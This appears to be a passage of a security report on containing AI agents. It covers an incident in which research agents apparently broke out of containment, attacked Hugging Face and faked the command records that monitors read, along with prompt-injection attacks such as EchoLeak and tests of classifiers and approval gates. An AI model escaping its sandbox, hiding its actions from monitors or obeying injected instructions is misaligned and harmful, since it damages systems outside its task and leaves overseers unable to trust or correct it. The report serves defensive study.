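| A monitor that reads the reasoning a model writes before it acts | It would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face | Whether the team would have stopped the run |
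| A model that reviews risky actions before they run | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested | The number of transcripts and the rate of false alarms |
| The instructions and software that surround Codex in normal use | Attempts to compromise infrastructure fell to less than 1% of the usual rate in preliminary experiments | Whether this holds when thousands of agents can share discoveries |

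The result for the reasoning monitor is encouraging. OpenAI claims that the monitor would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in. A page one day before would have come on 10 July, two days after the agents had reached the internet, though it might have come sooner. Staff had also already let one run continue after it set off an alarm, so they might not have acted on the page.

The action reviewer judged transcripts of agents that had run without a reviewer. If it had refused a live agent's command, the agent would probably have tried another, as these agents did when the network controls blocked them. The agents had also learned to fake their records. Wijk and colleagues found transcripts in which an agent appeared to run one command while a hidden process ran another, so a reviewer that saw only the recorded command would have judged the wrong one.

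About 7% of the transcripts contained such fakes. All of them were small tests, and the preparations were visible in the records. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors read. The two statements may refer to different runs. Either way, a company that relies on an action reviewer needs to keep agents away from the software that reports their actions.

The reduction to less than 1% is large, but the test involved many agents. If the same factor had applied to the 700 attackers, about seven would still have taken part. Those seven would have had far fewer discoveries to share, though a single agent found the flaw that first exposed Hugging Face's files.

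Hugging Face first learned of the attack from a model-based safeguard, a language model that the company uses to sort through security signals. The attack ran over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. This change suggests that no one read the early signals right away.

In this incident, safety classifiers are known to have blocked only the people investigating it. Hugging Face asked other companies' commercial models to analyse the attack logs, but they refused because the logs were full of real attack commands. It had to use GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers. OpenAI's classifiers also blocked Wijk and colleagues until the company switched them off for the investigation.

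### Neither new parts nor old parts

Sorted by class, the components don't support a simple rule about age.

| Component | Class | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Artifactory | General-purpose product | Failed through several defects, made worse by a shared credential |
| WebCache | Custom component, apparently | Failed in May because its rules allowed too much |
| Direct network controls | Unknown | Held against an agent with root |
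| Container around the agent | Hardened primitive and its settings | Failed on 9 July for an unexplained reason |
| Linux kernel under Artifactory | Hardened primitive | Failed on 19 July through a publicly known flaw |
| OpenAI's classifiers | Model-based safeguard | Absent |
| Hugging Face's alert sorting | Model-based safeguard | Detected the attack after it had begun |

Heeding Anthropic's warning about custom components would not have prevented this intrusion, because OpenAI was already using an established product, as the warning recommends. A short program that served a fixed set of packages and could not fetch anything on request might well have been safer, even if OpenAI had written it that month, because it would have had none of the functions that the agents exploited.

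The failures of Artifactory and the Linux kernel don't show that old components are the weak ones either. Artifactory was old, but few people had attacked it as a containment barrier. The Linux kernel has faced far more hostile testing, and it failed here through a flaw that its developers already knew about. Patching sooner could have prevented the kernel failure, but patching in June could not have closed Artifactory's flaws, which were still unknown.

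The three rules used to assign blame in the freight company's case lead to different answers here too. The earliest safeguard that could have stopped the agents was a classifier that OpenAI had turned off, and the last one inside OpenAI was Artifactory. The parts OpenAI changed afterwards include almost everything in its test environment.

### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and cut off outgoing network access for its research containers. It also required each container to run in a small virtual machine and blocked the containers' access to Artifactory, which it later removed from the research environment. By 25 July it had stopped all use of the research model behind most of the attack.

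The virtual machines address the container failure of 9 July, and a kernel flaw inside one would no longer give an agent control of the host. Other tests address how well virtual machines withstand AI agents. Removing Artifactory closed the agents' main route, which virtual machines would have left open because an agent can use a flawed package server as easily from a virtual machine as from a container.

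OpenAI's longer-term design puts high-risk code behind two independent layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one around the whole cluster, so that a single flaw should not be enough to get past both. OpenAI is also extending its reasoning monitor to training and testing, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a warning. Staff are now expected to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of being paged, a rule that would probably have stopped the run on 27 June. OpenAI is still building tools to halt tests across the company and to shut them down automatically if nobody responds.

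According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI is also changing how it trains its models to make them less likely to cheat or attack systems outside their task.

When their work requires it, high-risk workloads may still use a service that stores copies of internet content. This service is now in much the same position as Artifactory was, so a flaw in it could give agents another way out unless the second layer of network control stops them.

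## Counts of vulnerabilities and penetration tests

An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face shows how particular components failed, but not how often such components fail. To look for patterns, some researchers have classified hundreds of published vulnerabilities, and others have attacked whole products and recorded what failed.

### OpenClaw's 470 advisories

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging services such as Telegram and Slack. It can run commands, control a browser and edit files. It came out in November 2025 under another name and became very popular early in 2026, before it had a mature process for handling security reports. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) assigned each of 470 advisories (notices of vulnerabilities) filed against it between 31 January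 and 15 April to a layer of the program. The last column below regroups those layers into the four classes of component, which the researchers did not use.

| Layer | Job | Advisories | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Authenticates connections and passes messages between the other parts | 121 | Custom component |
| Channels | Receives messages and checks who sent them | 119 | Custom component |
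| Command policy | Decides which commands may run | 77 | Custom component |
| Tool dispatch | Carries out file, browser and other operations | 69 | Custom component |
| Container boundary | Sets up the Docker container around the agent's tools | 39 | Custom component, in the cases described |
| Plugins and skills | Installs and loads add-ons | 28 | Custom component and third-party content |
| Context window | Assembles the text that the model reads | 11 | Custom component, with the harm done through the model |
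| Operating system, model provider and links between agents | Connects OpenClaw to its surroundings | 6 | Mostly unclear |

The first four layers account for 386 advisories, or 82%, and no layer clearly belongs to another class. These counts mostly reflect how people file advisories, so they support Anthropic's warning about custom components much less than they appear to. As with Anthropic's list of reports, people report flaws in hardened primitives to other developers, so OpenClaw's list would contain almost none of them however often they occurred. Many of the flawed parts are also not safeguards. Tool dispatch, for example, mainly does the agent's work, unlike the command policy, which exists only to restrict the agent.

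The container layer is more informative because custom code interacts with a hardened primitive there. In the case that Suwansathit and colleagues examined most closely, OpenClaw passed settings to Docker without checking them. Anyone who could influence those settings could request a container with access to the host, and Docker would supply it. The fix added 691 lines of code and removed six, because OpenClaw had no existing check to correct and had relied entirely on Docker's default settings for isolation.

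The 470 advisories also came from far fewer than 470 separate mistakes. OpenClaw supported 15 messaging services, each with its own code for recognising senders. In an earlier set of 190 advisories, 13 arose because this code accepted display names or usernames, which people can change, instead of permanent account numbers. The developers had intended the code to match by name, and OpenClaw's automated tests had confirmed that it did. The mistake was in the specification, so more tests of the same kind would not have exposed it.

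The command policy repeatedly failed for a different reason. It checked a command's text on the assumption that the program that runs commands would interpret the text the same way the policy did. This assumption led to three bypasses, which people reported and OpenClaw fixed separately. The network proxies of Claude Code and Docker had a similar flaw in how they handled hostnames.

### Tests of whole products

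In a penetration test, a team attacks a product with its owner's permission and tries to get as far as it can. This can reveal weaknesses in the inner layers that a report of a single flaw leaves out. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests that IBM Research carried out in 2025 on unnamed proprietary agent products.

One product was an assistant that read bug reports on GitHub and proposed fixes. The testers hid instructions in a bug report that the model could read but developers viewing the page could not see. The assistant could run only the commands on an allowlist, and its developers had banned some dangerous options. But several allowed commands had lesser-known features that could run other commands, so the testers could run any command they wanted. The assistant's container did not stop them from connecting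 to their own server or reaching cloud storage that held copies of customers' code.

The other product let customers design their own chatbots and gave those chatbots a Python interpreter that ran in a container. When the testers asked for code that would give them remote control of the container, the model output a warning that the code might be unsafe, then wrote and ran it. The testers could also bypass the model by using a debugging tool. The product was meant to run customers' code, so its security depended on the container. The container had unrestricted outgoing network access and little filtering of system calls. It also held internal certificates and data left over from earlier sessions.

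The developers of the GitHub assistant had relied partly on user approval, reasoning that anyone who tagged a bug report for the assistant had consented to "any and all actions performed by the agent". They had also trusted their company's cloud infrastructure because it already hosted other applications. The infrastructure's monitoring did not flag the agent, whose actions came from a trusted internal service. As with OpenAI's package server, mature infrastructure was being used for a new job.

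Custom code was therefore only partly to blame. The custom command filter failed, but the containers, an old technology, also failed to confine the testers because nobody had configured them for hostile code.

Eykholt and colleagues argue that many vulnerabilities in agents belong to long-known classes, but they don't count how many of their own findings do. Most seem to, since an incomplete command filter, an open network connection, leftover secrets and shared storage are familiar problems in ordinary cloud software. Prompt injection was the newer element, but the chatbot platform's debugging tool made it unnecessary.

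To find out whether agents had improved since 2025, the team reviewed OpenClaw as of February 2026. It had more defences than the two products tested, including several levels of allowlists, hardened containers and malware scans of add-ons. But the main session still ran outside the sandbox by default with all the user's privileges, and a hijacked agent could rewrite OpenClaw's own settings and code. Users could easily misconfigure the allowlists because their precedence rules were so complicated. Version 2.0 added another sandbox for untrusted code, also off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026). The comparison is weak evidence of progress, since OpenClaw is a different product from the two tested, and Eykholt and colleagues don't report whether the makers of those two fixed them.

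Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, tried the same 16 attacks on four agents. Besides OpenClaw, they tested IronClaw, a security-focused reimplementation in Rust; Nanobot, which has a deliberately small core; and Nvidia's NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container. Each attack came through a malicious add-on or a message from another user. They reset the agent's virtual machine before every run and used monitoring in the Linux kernel to check what the agent had actually done. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three tries.

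| Agent | First code published | All successful attacks | Attacks that a sandbox should stop | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | November 2025 | 16 of 16 | 5 of 5 | 11 of 11 |
| NemoClaw | March 2026 | 11 of 16 | 1 of 5 | 10 of 11 |
| IronClaw | February 2026 | 7 of 12 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 7 |
| Nanobot | February 2026 | 7 of 15 | 0 of 5 | 7 of 10 |

Pirch and colleagues blame OpenClaw's result on its many features, its immature code and a gap between its documented security plans and what its developers had built. For example, its audit tool checked add-ons for a dangerous function but recognised only one way of writing it. They credit IronClaw's better result to its focus on security and its smaller set of features. Four of the attacks did not apply to IronClaw, and Nanobot did better than IronClaw as a share of applicable attacks.

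The sandbox column is the best evidence here for established isolation techniques. NemoClaw, IronClaw and Nanobot together blocked 13 of the 15 attacks that a sandbox should stop, but only 5 of the 28 others. Nanobot's sandbox is off by default, but the researchers had switched it on. Stealing another user's data and sending messages to people the agent had no reason to contact worked on all four agents, and none of them had any protection against either attack.

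The choice of model seems to have made little difference. The main tests used an open-weight Qwen model. When the researchers repeated the attacks on IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, most still worked, some after rewording.

### New code and old mistakes

People often merge the claim that the code behind such flaws is new with the claim that the type of mistake is old. Both are true of OpenClaw's sender check, which was a few months old when people reported that it relied on a name anyone could adopt. But the kernel flaw that OpenAI's agents used in July was an old type of mistake in old code.

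There is fairly strong evidence that the mistakes are old. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 advisories published in GitHub's database between January 2025 and January 2026 that mentioned language models or related software. They compared the advisories' labels from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue of programming mistakes. The most common label was code injection, with 24 cases, followed by command injection and unsafe handling of stored objects, with 22 each. The researchers found no new type of programming mistake specific to language models.

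This result comes partly from the method, because whoever files an advisory picks a label from an existing catalogue, and a new kind of mistake would tend to get the closest old label. Shifat and colleagues therefore also classified 100 of the advisories using a list of risks written for AI applications. Two of them labelled each advisory independently, with good agreement. They judged that 20% involved giving a model too much power and 18% involved prompt injection, neither of which the CWE labels show. An advisory may describe an ordinary injection flaw without mentioning that an attacker can reach it by prompting a model.

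The two claims lead to different remedies. If code fails because it is new, a company can use something older or wait for others to test the new code. If it fails because of a familiar type of mistake, the company can look for that mistake before release, whatever the code's age. Old code can contain the same type of mistake, so an established component helps only if its developers have already found and removed it.

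Developers who patch one flaw don't always find others like it. *X.js* (2026), a study of vulnerabilities in software for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs, measured how often a new advisory involved a type of flaw that the same package had already patched. This was true of 50 of the 56 OpenClaw advisories in its data (89%), and of 34% of the 2026 advisories for other packages. These are not necessarily failed repairs, since the new advisory may concern different code, and more searching may have exposed old flaws. But OpenClaw's figure suggests that its developers often fixed only the reported case.

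### Eleven attacks and the case for system-level defences

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities and security groups, recommends treating the model as untrusted and enforcing security rules outside it, as an operating system does with the programs it runs. The researchers analyse eleven attacks on real products and identify the long-established security principles that each one violated.

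Two of these principles, least privilege and complete mediation, are on Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 list. Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task needs, and complete mediation means checking every request. Tamper resistance keeps the agent from altering the parts that enforce the rules. Secure information flow keeps private data from reaching places it should not go. The last principle is to design for human mistakes, such as approving a harmful request.

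All eleven attacks violated secure information flow, so the table lists only the other principles they violated. The paper's summary and detailed discussion give different lists of principles for ChatGPT's memory, ChatGPT Operator and Cursor, and the table uses the longer list for each.

| Attack | What happened | Other principles that could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Hidden instructions made it put private data into a link | Least privilege, complete mediation |
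| ChatGPT memory | Untrusted text planted lasting instructions in its memory | Least privilege, tamper resistance |
| Claude Code | A command that needed no approval leaked secrets | Least privilege |
| Devin, exposed files | A hijacked coding agent opened its files to the internet | Least privilege |
| Devin, leaked secrets | The agent sent out secrets with its ordinary tools | Least privilege |
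| Amp | A coding agent changed its own security settings | Tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek | The chatbot's output ran as code in the user's browser | Complete mediation |
| Terminal DiLLMa | A model's output contained codes that controlled the user's terminal | Complete mediation |
| ChatGPT Operator | A web page made the agent copy personal data from another site | Design for human mistakes |
| Cursor | A work ticket made the agent leak secrets | Least privilege, complete mediation, tamper resistance |
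| AI ClickFix | A web page tricked an agent into running a command | Least privilege, design for human mistakes |

The analysis is good evidence that many different weaknesses let data out, but it is not good evidence of how common each one is. Ten of the eleven attacks come from Johann Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red, which is also one of the authors' affiliations. The researchers did not rebuild the products with better defences and repeat the attacks, so their claims about which defences would have stopped them are plausible but untested.

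Secure information flow, the one principle that covers all eleven, is also hard to apply to agents. A system can label private data and track where it goes, but a language model mixes everything it reads, so for now the only safe assumption is that its output carries every label of its input. Soon everything is labelled private, and the agent can't send anything. The researchers present this as an open problem.

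Claims about which defence stops which attack are often untested. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents and found 660 cases in which a source linked a safeguard to an attack. Only 278 of those links had been tested directly, and the protection was strong in 32 of them.

The systems paper gives several reasons not to rely on the model alone. Attackers have kept finding ways past learned defences, first in image recognition and then in language models. Instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous, so a model may misjudge what the user has authorised. Small changes to a harmful input can change the model's answer. A second model that checks the first has the same weaknesses, and nobody can prove that it will always apply the intended rule. The researchers accept that better models reduce successful attacks, and they recommend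 using both kinds of defence.

Puppala, Hossain and colleagues (2026) provide some experimental support in *AGENT-FENCE*. They put the same language model into eight agent designs and attacked each one over conversations of many turns. The average rate of security failures ranged from 29% for LangGraph, the lowest, to 51% for AutoGPT. Since the model didn't change, the difference came from the software around it. The experiment didn't measure how much a more resistant model would have helped.

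Capable agents can break system-level defences too, as OpenAI's did in July. The systems paper attributes this to OpenAI not fully applying the principles. The package server could make internet requests on the agents' behalf, so the network controls did not check everything. That is a fair account of the incident, but almost any escape could be explained the same way afterwards. The principles can't show in advance that a particular boundary is strong enough, so someone still has to test it.

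### The missing denominators

Suppose that people have found 40 flaws in a new component and 4 in an old one. The made-up figures below show how much the comparison between them depends on what the flaw count is divided by.

| Measure | New component | Old component |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 40 | 4 |
| Lines of code | 20,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Flaws per 10,000 lines | 20 | 0.02 |
| Hours of search | 8,000 | 200 |
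| Flaws per 1,000 hours | 5 | 20 |
| Systems exposed to attack | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flaws per 10,000 exposed systems | 40 | 0.04 |

People found ten times as many flaws in the new component as in the old one, and a thousand times as many per line of code. But per hour of search, they found flaws in the old component four times as fast. The hourly comparison is somewhat unfair to the old component, because the first 200 hours of a search usually turn up the easiest flaws. A fair test would give equally skilled people the same number of hours on each component.

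A low number of flaws per exposed system is a good sign if attackers have been trying hard to break into those systems. But each flaw in the old component affects up to a million systems, so its 4 flaws could cause more total damage than the new component's 40.

Suwansathit and colleagues do not report how many lines of code OpenClaw has or how many hours people spent searching it for flaws. The number of advisories rose from 190 to 470 in about two months as more people looked, while the product was also changing. *ASTELD* (2026), a study that classifies AI agents, cites reports of more than 500,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet, of which over 15,000 were open to attack through known flaws that let an outsider run commands. That is about 3%, if the two figures cover the same installations. This share is more informative for a user than the number of advisories, because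 it reflects the flaws people had left unpatched.

Vulnerability counts for old code can also rise because searches improve. Linux developers fixed about 3,000 numbered kernel vulnerabilities a year in 2024 and 2025, then 8,283 in the first eleven months of 2026, according to *Security Fix Dynamics* (2026). The median age of the flaws also rose, from a little over three years to 4.9. If the kernel had simply become worse, we would expect the flaws to be younger, so much of the increase probably came from better searches of old code.

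A count of zero is also hard to interpret. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparison of isolation software, calls it "the absence of a finding, not the presence of soundness". Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines, had no published flaws that let code escape from them until two appeared in 2026.

Some studies report vulnerabilities as a share of the components examined. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, scanned 31,132 add-ons for agents and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them. They scanned every add-on in the same way, so they could also compare groups. The odds of a vulnerability were about twice as high for add-ons that included executable scripts as for those that didn't. The overall percentage still depends on what their scanner classifies as a vulnerability.

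### Missing records and misleading scores

Even the raw counts vary by source. OpenClaw had published 602 advisories by 15 May, according to *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026). Pirch and colleagues, writing the same month, report just over 100 CVEs, and the X.js dataset contains 56 advisories. These figures are compatible because a project can publish an advisory without requesting a CVE number, and X.js covers only certain types of flaw. But the choice of database could make OpenClaw look five times better or worse in a comparison with another product.

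For 130 of the 602 advisories, the researchers could not find the code change that fixed the flaw. Without that change, people outside the project cannot easily date the flaw or check which component was at fault, as the ageing studies did. Other fixes, such as the one for Claude Code's hostname flaw, have no public vulnerability record. IBM's paper gives no record numbers for the flaws in the two products it tested, so a database search would not show that either product had failed.

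A maker may also know about a flaw long before the public does. At the 2026 Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin, competitors demonstrated flaws in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), several attempts on Claude Code and Codex used vulnerabilities already reported to the maker.

The backlog can be far larger for older software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's project to find flaws in other people's software had produced 37,966 findings by November. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, could trace only 442 CVEs to the project. Some findings are duplicates or mistakes, and many await checking, so the real number of unrecorded flaws is unknown. But a comparison of mature software with new agents based on CVEs would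 miss most of what the project has found.

Vulnerability counts treat unequal flaws as equal, and severity scores don't solve this because sources can score the same flaw differently. For the Claude Code flaw that exposed developers' API keys, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* lists a severity of 7.5 out of 10, while *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) lists 5.3. A count limited to flaws rated 7 or higher would include this flaw under the first score but not the second.

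A score also covers only one flaw at a time, and attackers can combine several. Suwansathit and colleagues described how an attacker who had influenced the model could combine three OpenClaw flaws, each rated moderate or high, to steal an access token, rewrite the list of approved commands and run anything on the user's computer.

The same library flaw can also matter more in one agent than in another. *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems* (2026) ran vulnerable and repaired versions of open-source components in agents and traced the differences. Some effects stayed inside the software that runs the agent, while others reached the text the model reads and could influence what the model does next. A general severity score can't distinguish these cases, because whoever assigns it doesn't know which agent will use the library or what that agent is allowed to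 do.

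## How often classifiers and guardrail models miss

Vulnerability counts are a poor measure of how well model-based safeguards work, because these safeguards make mistakes even when their code works as intended. The useful figures are how often they miss something harmful and how often they block something harmless.

### Scores and thresholds

A typical classifier gives each input a score for how harmful it seems and blocks anything that reaches a set threshold. Some harmless inputs score higher than some harmful ones, so no threshold separates the two groups perfectly. A lower threshold catches more harmful inputs but also blocks more harmless ones. A miss rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

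The action classifier in Claude Code's auto mode makes this tradeoff in two stages. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is instructed to block when in doubt. The second reviews only the actions the first flagged, and reasons before deciding. When Anthropic introduced the feature, it reported how each stage performed.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, in 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
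| Dangerous actions missed, in 52 real cases of overeager behaviour | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, in 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager agent goes beyond what the user authorised while trying to help, for example by using a password it happened to find. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

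### Ten risky commands in ten thousand

Suppose an agent issues 10,000 commands, of which 10 are risky. At Anthropic's rates, the full classifier would catch about 8 of the risky commands, miss 2 and block 40 harmless ones. The first stage alone would catch about 9 but block 850 harmless ones. Adding the second stage therefore avoids about 810 needless blocks but lets one more risky command through.

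Only about one in six blocked commands would be risky, despite the low false-alarm rate, because harmless commands are so much more common. *StepShield* (2026), a study of detectors for agents that go beyond their instructions, tested a model that caught 95.4% of bad cases with a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. Bad cases made up 8.1% of the test, and 60% of the model's alerts were correct. If only one case in a thousand were bad, as in the example above, fewer than 2% of its alerts would be correct.

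False alarms do little harm in auto mode. The agent receives the reason for each block and usually finds another way, and the user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A miss can do far more harm if the command deletes a production database. Misses also increase with use, so a company whose agents issued a million commands with the same share of risky ones would have about 170.

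False alarms add up when a safeguard checks many rules at once. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested 24 models that compared an agent's proposed actions with 23 rules, such as a rule against permanently deleting data. One model, Jev 1.14, wrongly applied a rule only 2.5% of the time when each rule was a single sentence. But one wrong match was enough to interrupt the agent, so the model interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions.

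Adding examples of what each rule did and did not cover cut those interruptions to 4.8% and raised the share of hazards detected from 89.3% to 98.2%. Moving a threshold can't improve both figures, so some of the errors came from vague rules. Beno's company sells a product of this kind, and AI models wrote and labelled the test cases. However, the added examples helped nearly every model tested.

### One attempt and a hundred

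Anthropic reported that about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The success rate rose to 5–6% when the attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt to earlier failures. Both rates measure the model's own resistance, without a separate classifier checking its actions.

If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. Rounding may be one reason the reported figure is lower. A true single-attempt rate of 0.055%, for example, would round to 0.1% but give about 5.4% after 100 attempts.

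Another possible reason is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack never works on 93 of 100 tasks and works 1.4% of the time on each of the other seven. The average success rate for a single attempt is still about 0.1%, but after 100 attempts per task the attacker has succeeded on only 5.3% of tasks, because most of the attempts are on tasks where the attack never works. Adapting raises the figure, since an attacker who learns from failures should do better than one who repeats the same attack. A single-attempt rate therefore can't predict how well a model will withstand a persistent attacker, so the rate over repeated attempts has to be measured too.

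### Anthropic's case for auto mode

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with human approval. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts refused about 5% of the time.

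The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Even so, the gap is very large, and the decline over a session fits the approval fatigue that Anthropic had seen in real use. The result supports replacing habitual approval with a classifier, but it doesn't show that a classifier is better than careful review. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

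Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three newer Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when the same models ran without auto mode, so there were almost no successful attacks for the classifier to block. The attacks had been developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, and were not adapted to the models tested.

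In OpenAI's Codex, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with the reviewer on, a reduction of about two-thirds. OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer. Willison (2026) wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved prompt injection for Claude Code, but wanted more independent confirmation.

### Independent tests

The first independent test of auto mode gave much worse results. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 tasks such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting stale files. The requests were often vague, and the items the user meant were alongside similar ones the agent was supposed to leave alone. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe ones.

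More than a third of all actions never reached the classifier. Auto mode allows edits to files inside the project without a check, on the grounds that developers can review and reverse them. In these tasks some project files controlled real jobs and stored data, so an agent that couldn't find the usual command could edit the file instead. These edits accounted for 51 of the 115 misses. A better classifier would not have prevented them, because the fault was in a custom component, whose fixed rule about what to check was wrongly specified.

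The classifier also did badly on the actions it did check, missing 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocking 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues stress that their rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose cases near the limit of what the user had authorised. Auto mode has also changed since April. But the tasks almost exclusively tested a weakness Anthropic had identified, that the classifier misjudges how far a user's consent extends.

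Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, asked whether such approvers fail because they are too lenient or because they lack information. A command to run a project's script can look identical whether the script builds the software or deletes it. The researchers built an approver called Caper, which runs each command in a disposable copy of the workspace and gives a model a short report of its effects. If the model objects, Caper restores the workspace to its earlier state.

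The comparison with existing systems used 682 coding tasks that could go wrong in various ways and 102 tasks in which a tool secretly destroyed a file. Each of the 102 had a harmless counterpart with the same request and command.

| Outcome | No approver | Auto mode | Caper |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tasks that ended in harm | 19.7% | 14.8% | 6.7% |
| Hidden-harm tasks that ended in harm | 71.6% | 62.7% | 7.8% |
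| Harmless twins blocked | Not applicable | 3.9% | 1.0% |

The auto mode tested here used GPT-5.6 Luna as its classifier instead of Anthropic's model, so these rates don't describe the product people use. The comparison still shows how much the information given to a classifier matters. Without the report of effects, Caper's model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. The report allowed it to block dangerous commands while letting more of the harmless ones through.

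Caper can't undo anything that leaves the sandbox, so it has to cut off the network while it tests a command. The researchers didn't test it against attackers who knew about Caper and tried to make a tool behave well during the trial run.

Auto mode's miss rate was 17% on Anthropic's set of overeager actions, 11% on the commands shown to paid testers and 81% on Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks. The miss rate depends on what a particular agent is asked to do, so a company can get a better estimate than these figures give by testing the classifier on its own agents' work.

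### EchoLeak

A classifier was one of several layers that failed in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. Researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could make Copilot leak internal data by sending an employee an email with hidden instructions. The attack worked once the employee asked Copilot a question that led it to read the email, and the employee didn't have to click anything. The flaw, CVE-2025-32711, is known as EchoLeak.

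*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an email attack on Copilot that got past three defences. Microsoft's prompt-injection classifier did not recognise the email as an attack. A filter that should have removed outside links from Copilot's answers missed one form of link. The last defence, a list of sites from which the user's browser could load content, included a Microsoft service that could pass requests on to other addresses.

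In this report's terms, the classifier had a miss and the link filter had a defect. The list had a wrong specification, much like Cowork's allowlist, but the browser enforced it correctly.

Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, before public disclosure in June. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

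### What fixed rules can enforce

Ordinary code could do some of the work that companies give to classifiers. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined fixed checks on an agent's actions, which they call symbolic guardrails. For example, an airline's booking agent may be told never to cancel a flight that the customer has already taken. A developer can put that rule in the model's prompt and hope the model follows it, or make the cancellation tool check the date.

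The researchers reviewed the rules for three agents: an airline booking assistant, a car's voice assistant and an assistant for medical records. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant rules (74%). Of these, 88 needed only simple measures, such as checking a tool's inputs or requiring the user to confirm. The researchers then ran the agents with and without these checks.

| Agent | Model | Tasks that broke an enforceable rule, without checks | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
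|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Completion rates rose with the checks in every row, although the increases for the airline agent were small enough to be chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that an agent whose action is refused learns which rule it broke and can try again, whereas an unchecked agent finishes the task wrongly.

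With the checks on, no task broke an enforceable rule, but that result was guaranteed because the same checks defined what counted as a violation. A check is also custom code and can have defects, as OpenClaw's command policy did. The researchers left out ten of the medical rules because writing them required expert knowledge they didn't have.

Code could not enforce four kinds of rules: those about the agent's tone, making up information, following a set procedure, and common-sense judgments such as whether a customer has really asked for compensation. Developers can make some of these rules enforceable by redesigning the agent or narrowing the rule, but the result may not fully serve the rule's original purpose.

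The results apply best to agents with a narrow job. It is much harder to list in advance everything a coding agent with a command line should not do. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents, and none of the 55 for general-purpose agents had a set of checkable rules that applied across all its tasks.

### What only a model can judge

A system-call filter can stop a program from deleting files, but it can't detect whether the user wanted them deleted. An agent that deletes an old branch of a project makes the same system calls whether the branch belongs to its user or to a colleague. Someone or something has to compare the action with the request, and a classifier can do that thousands of times a day without the fatigue that affects human reviewers.

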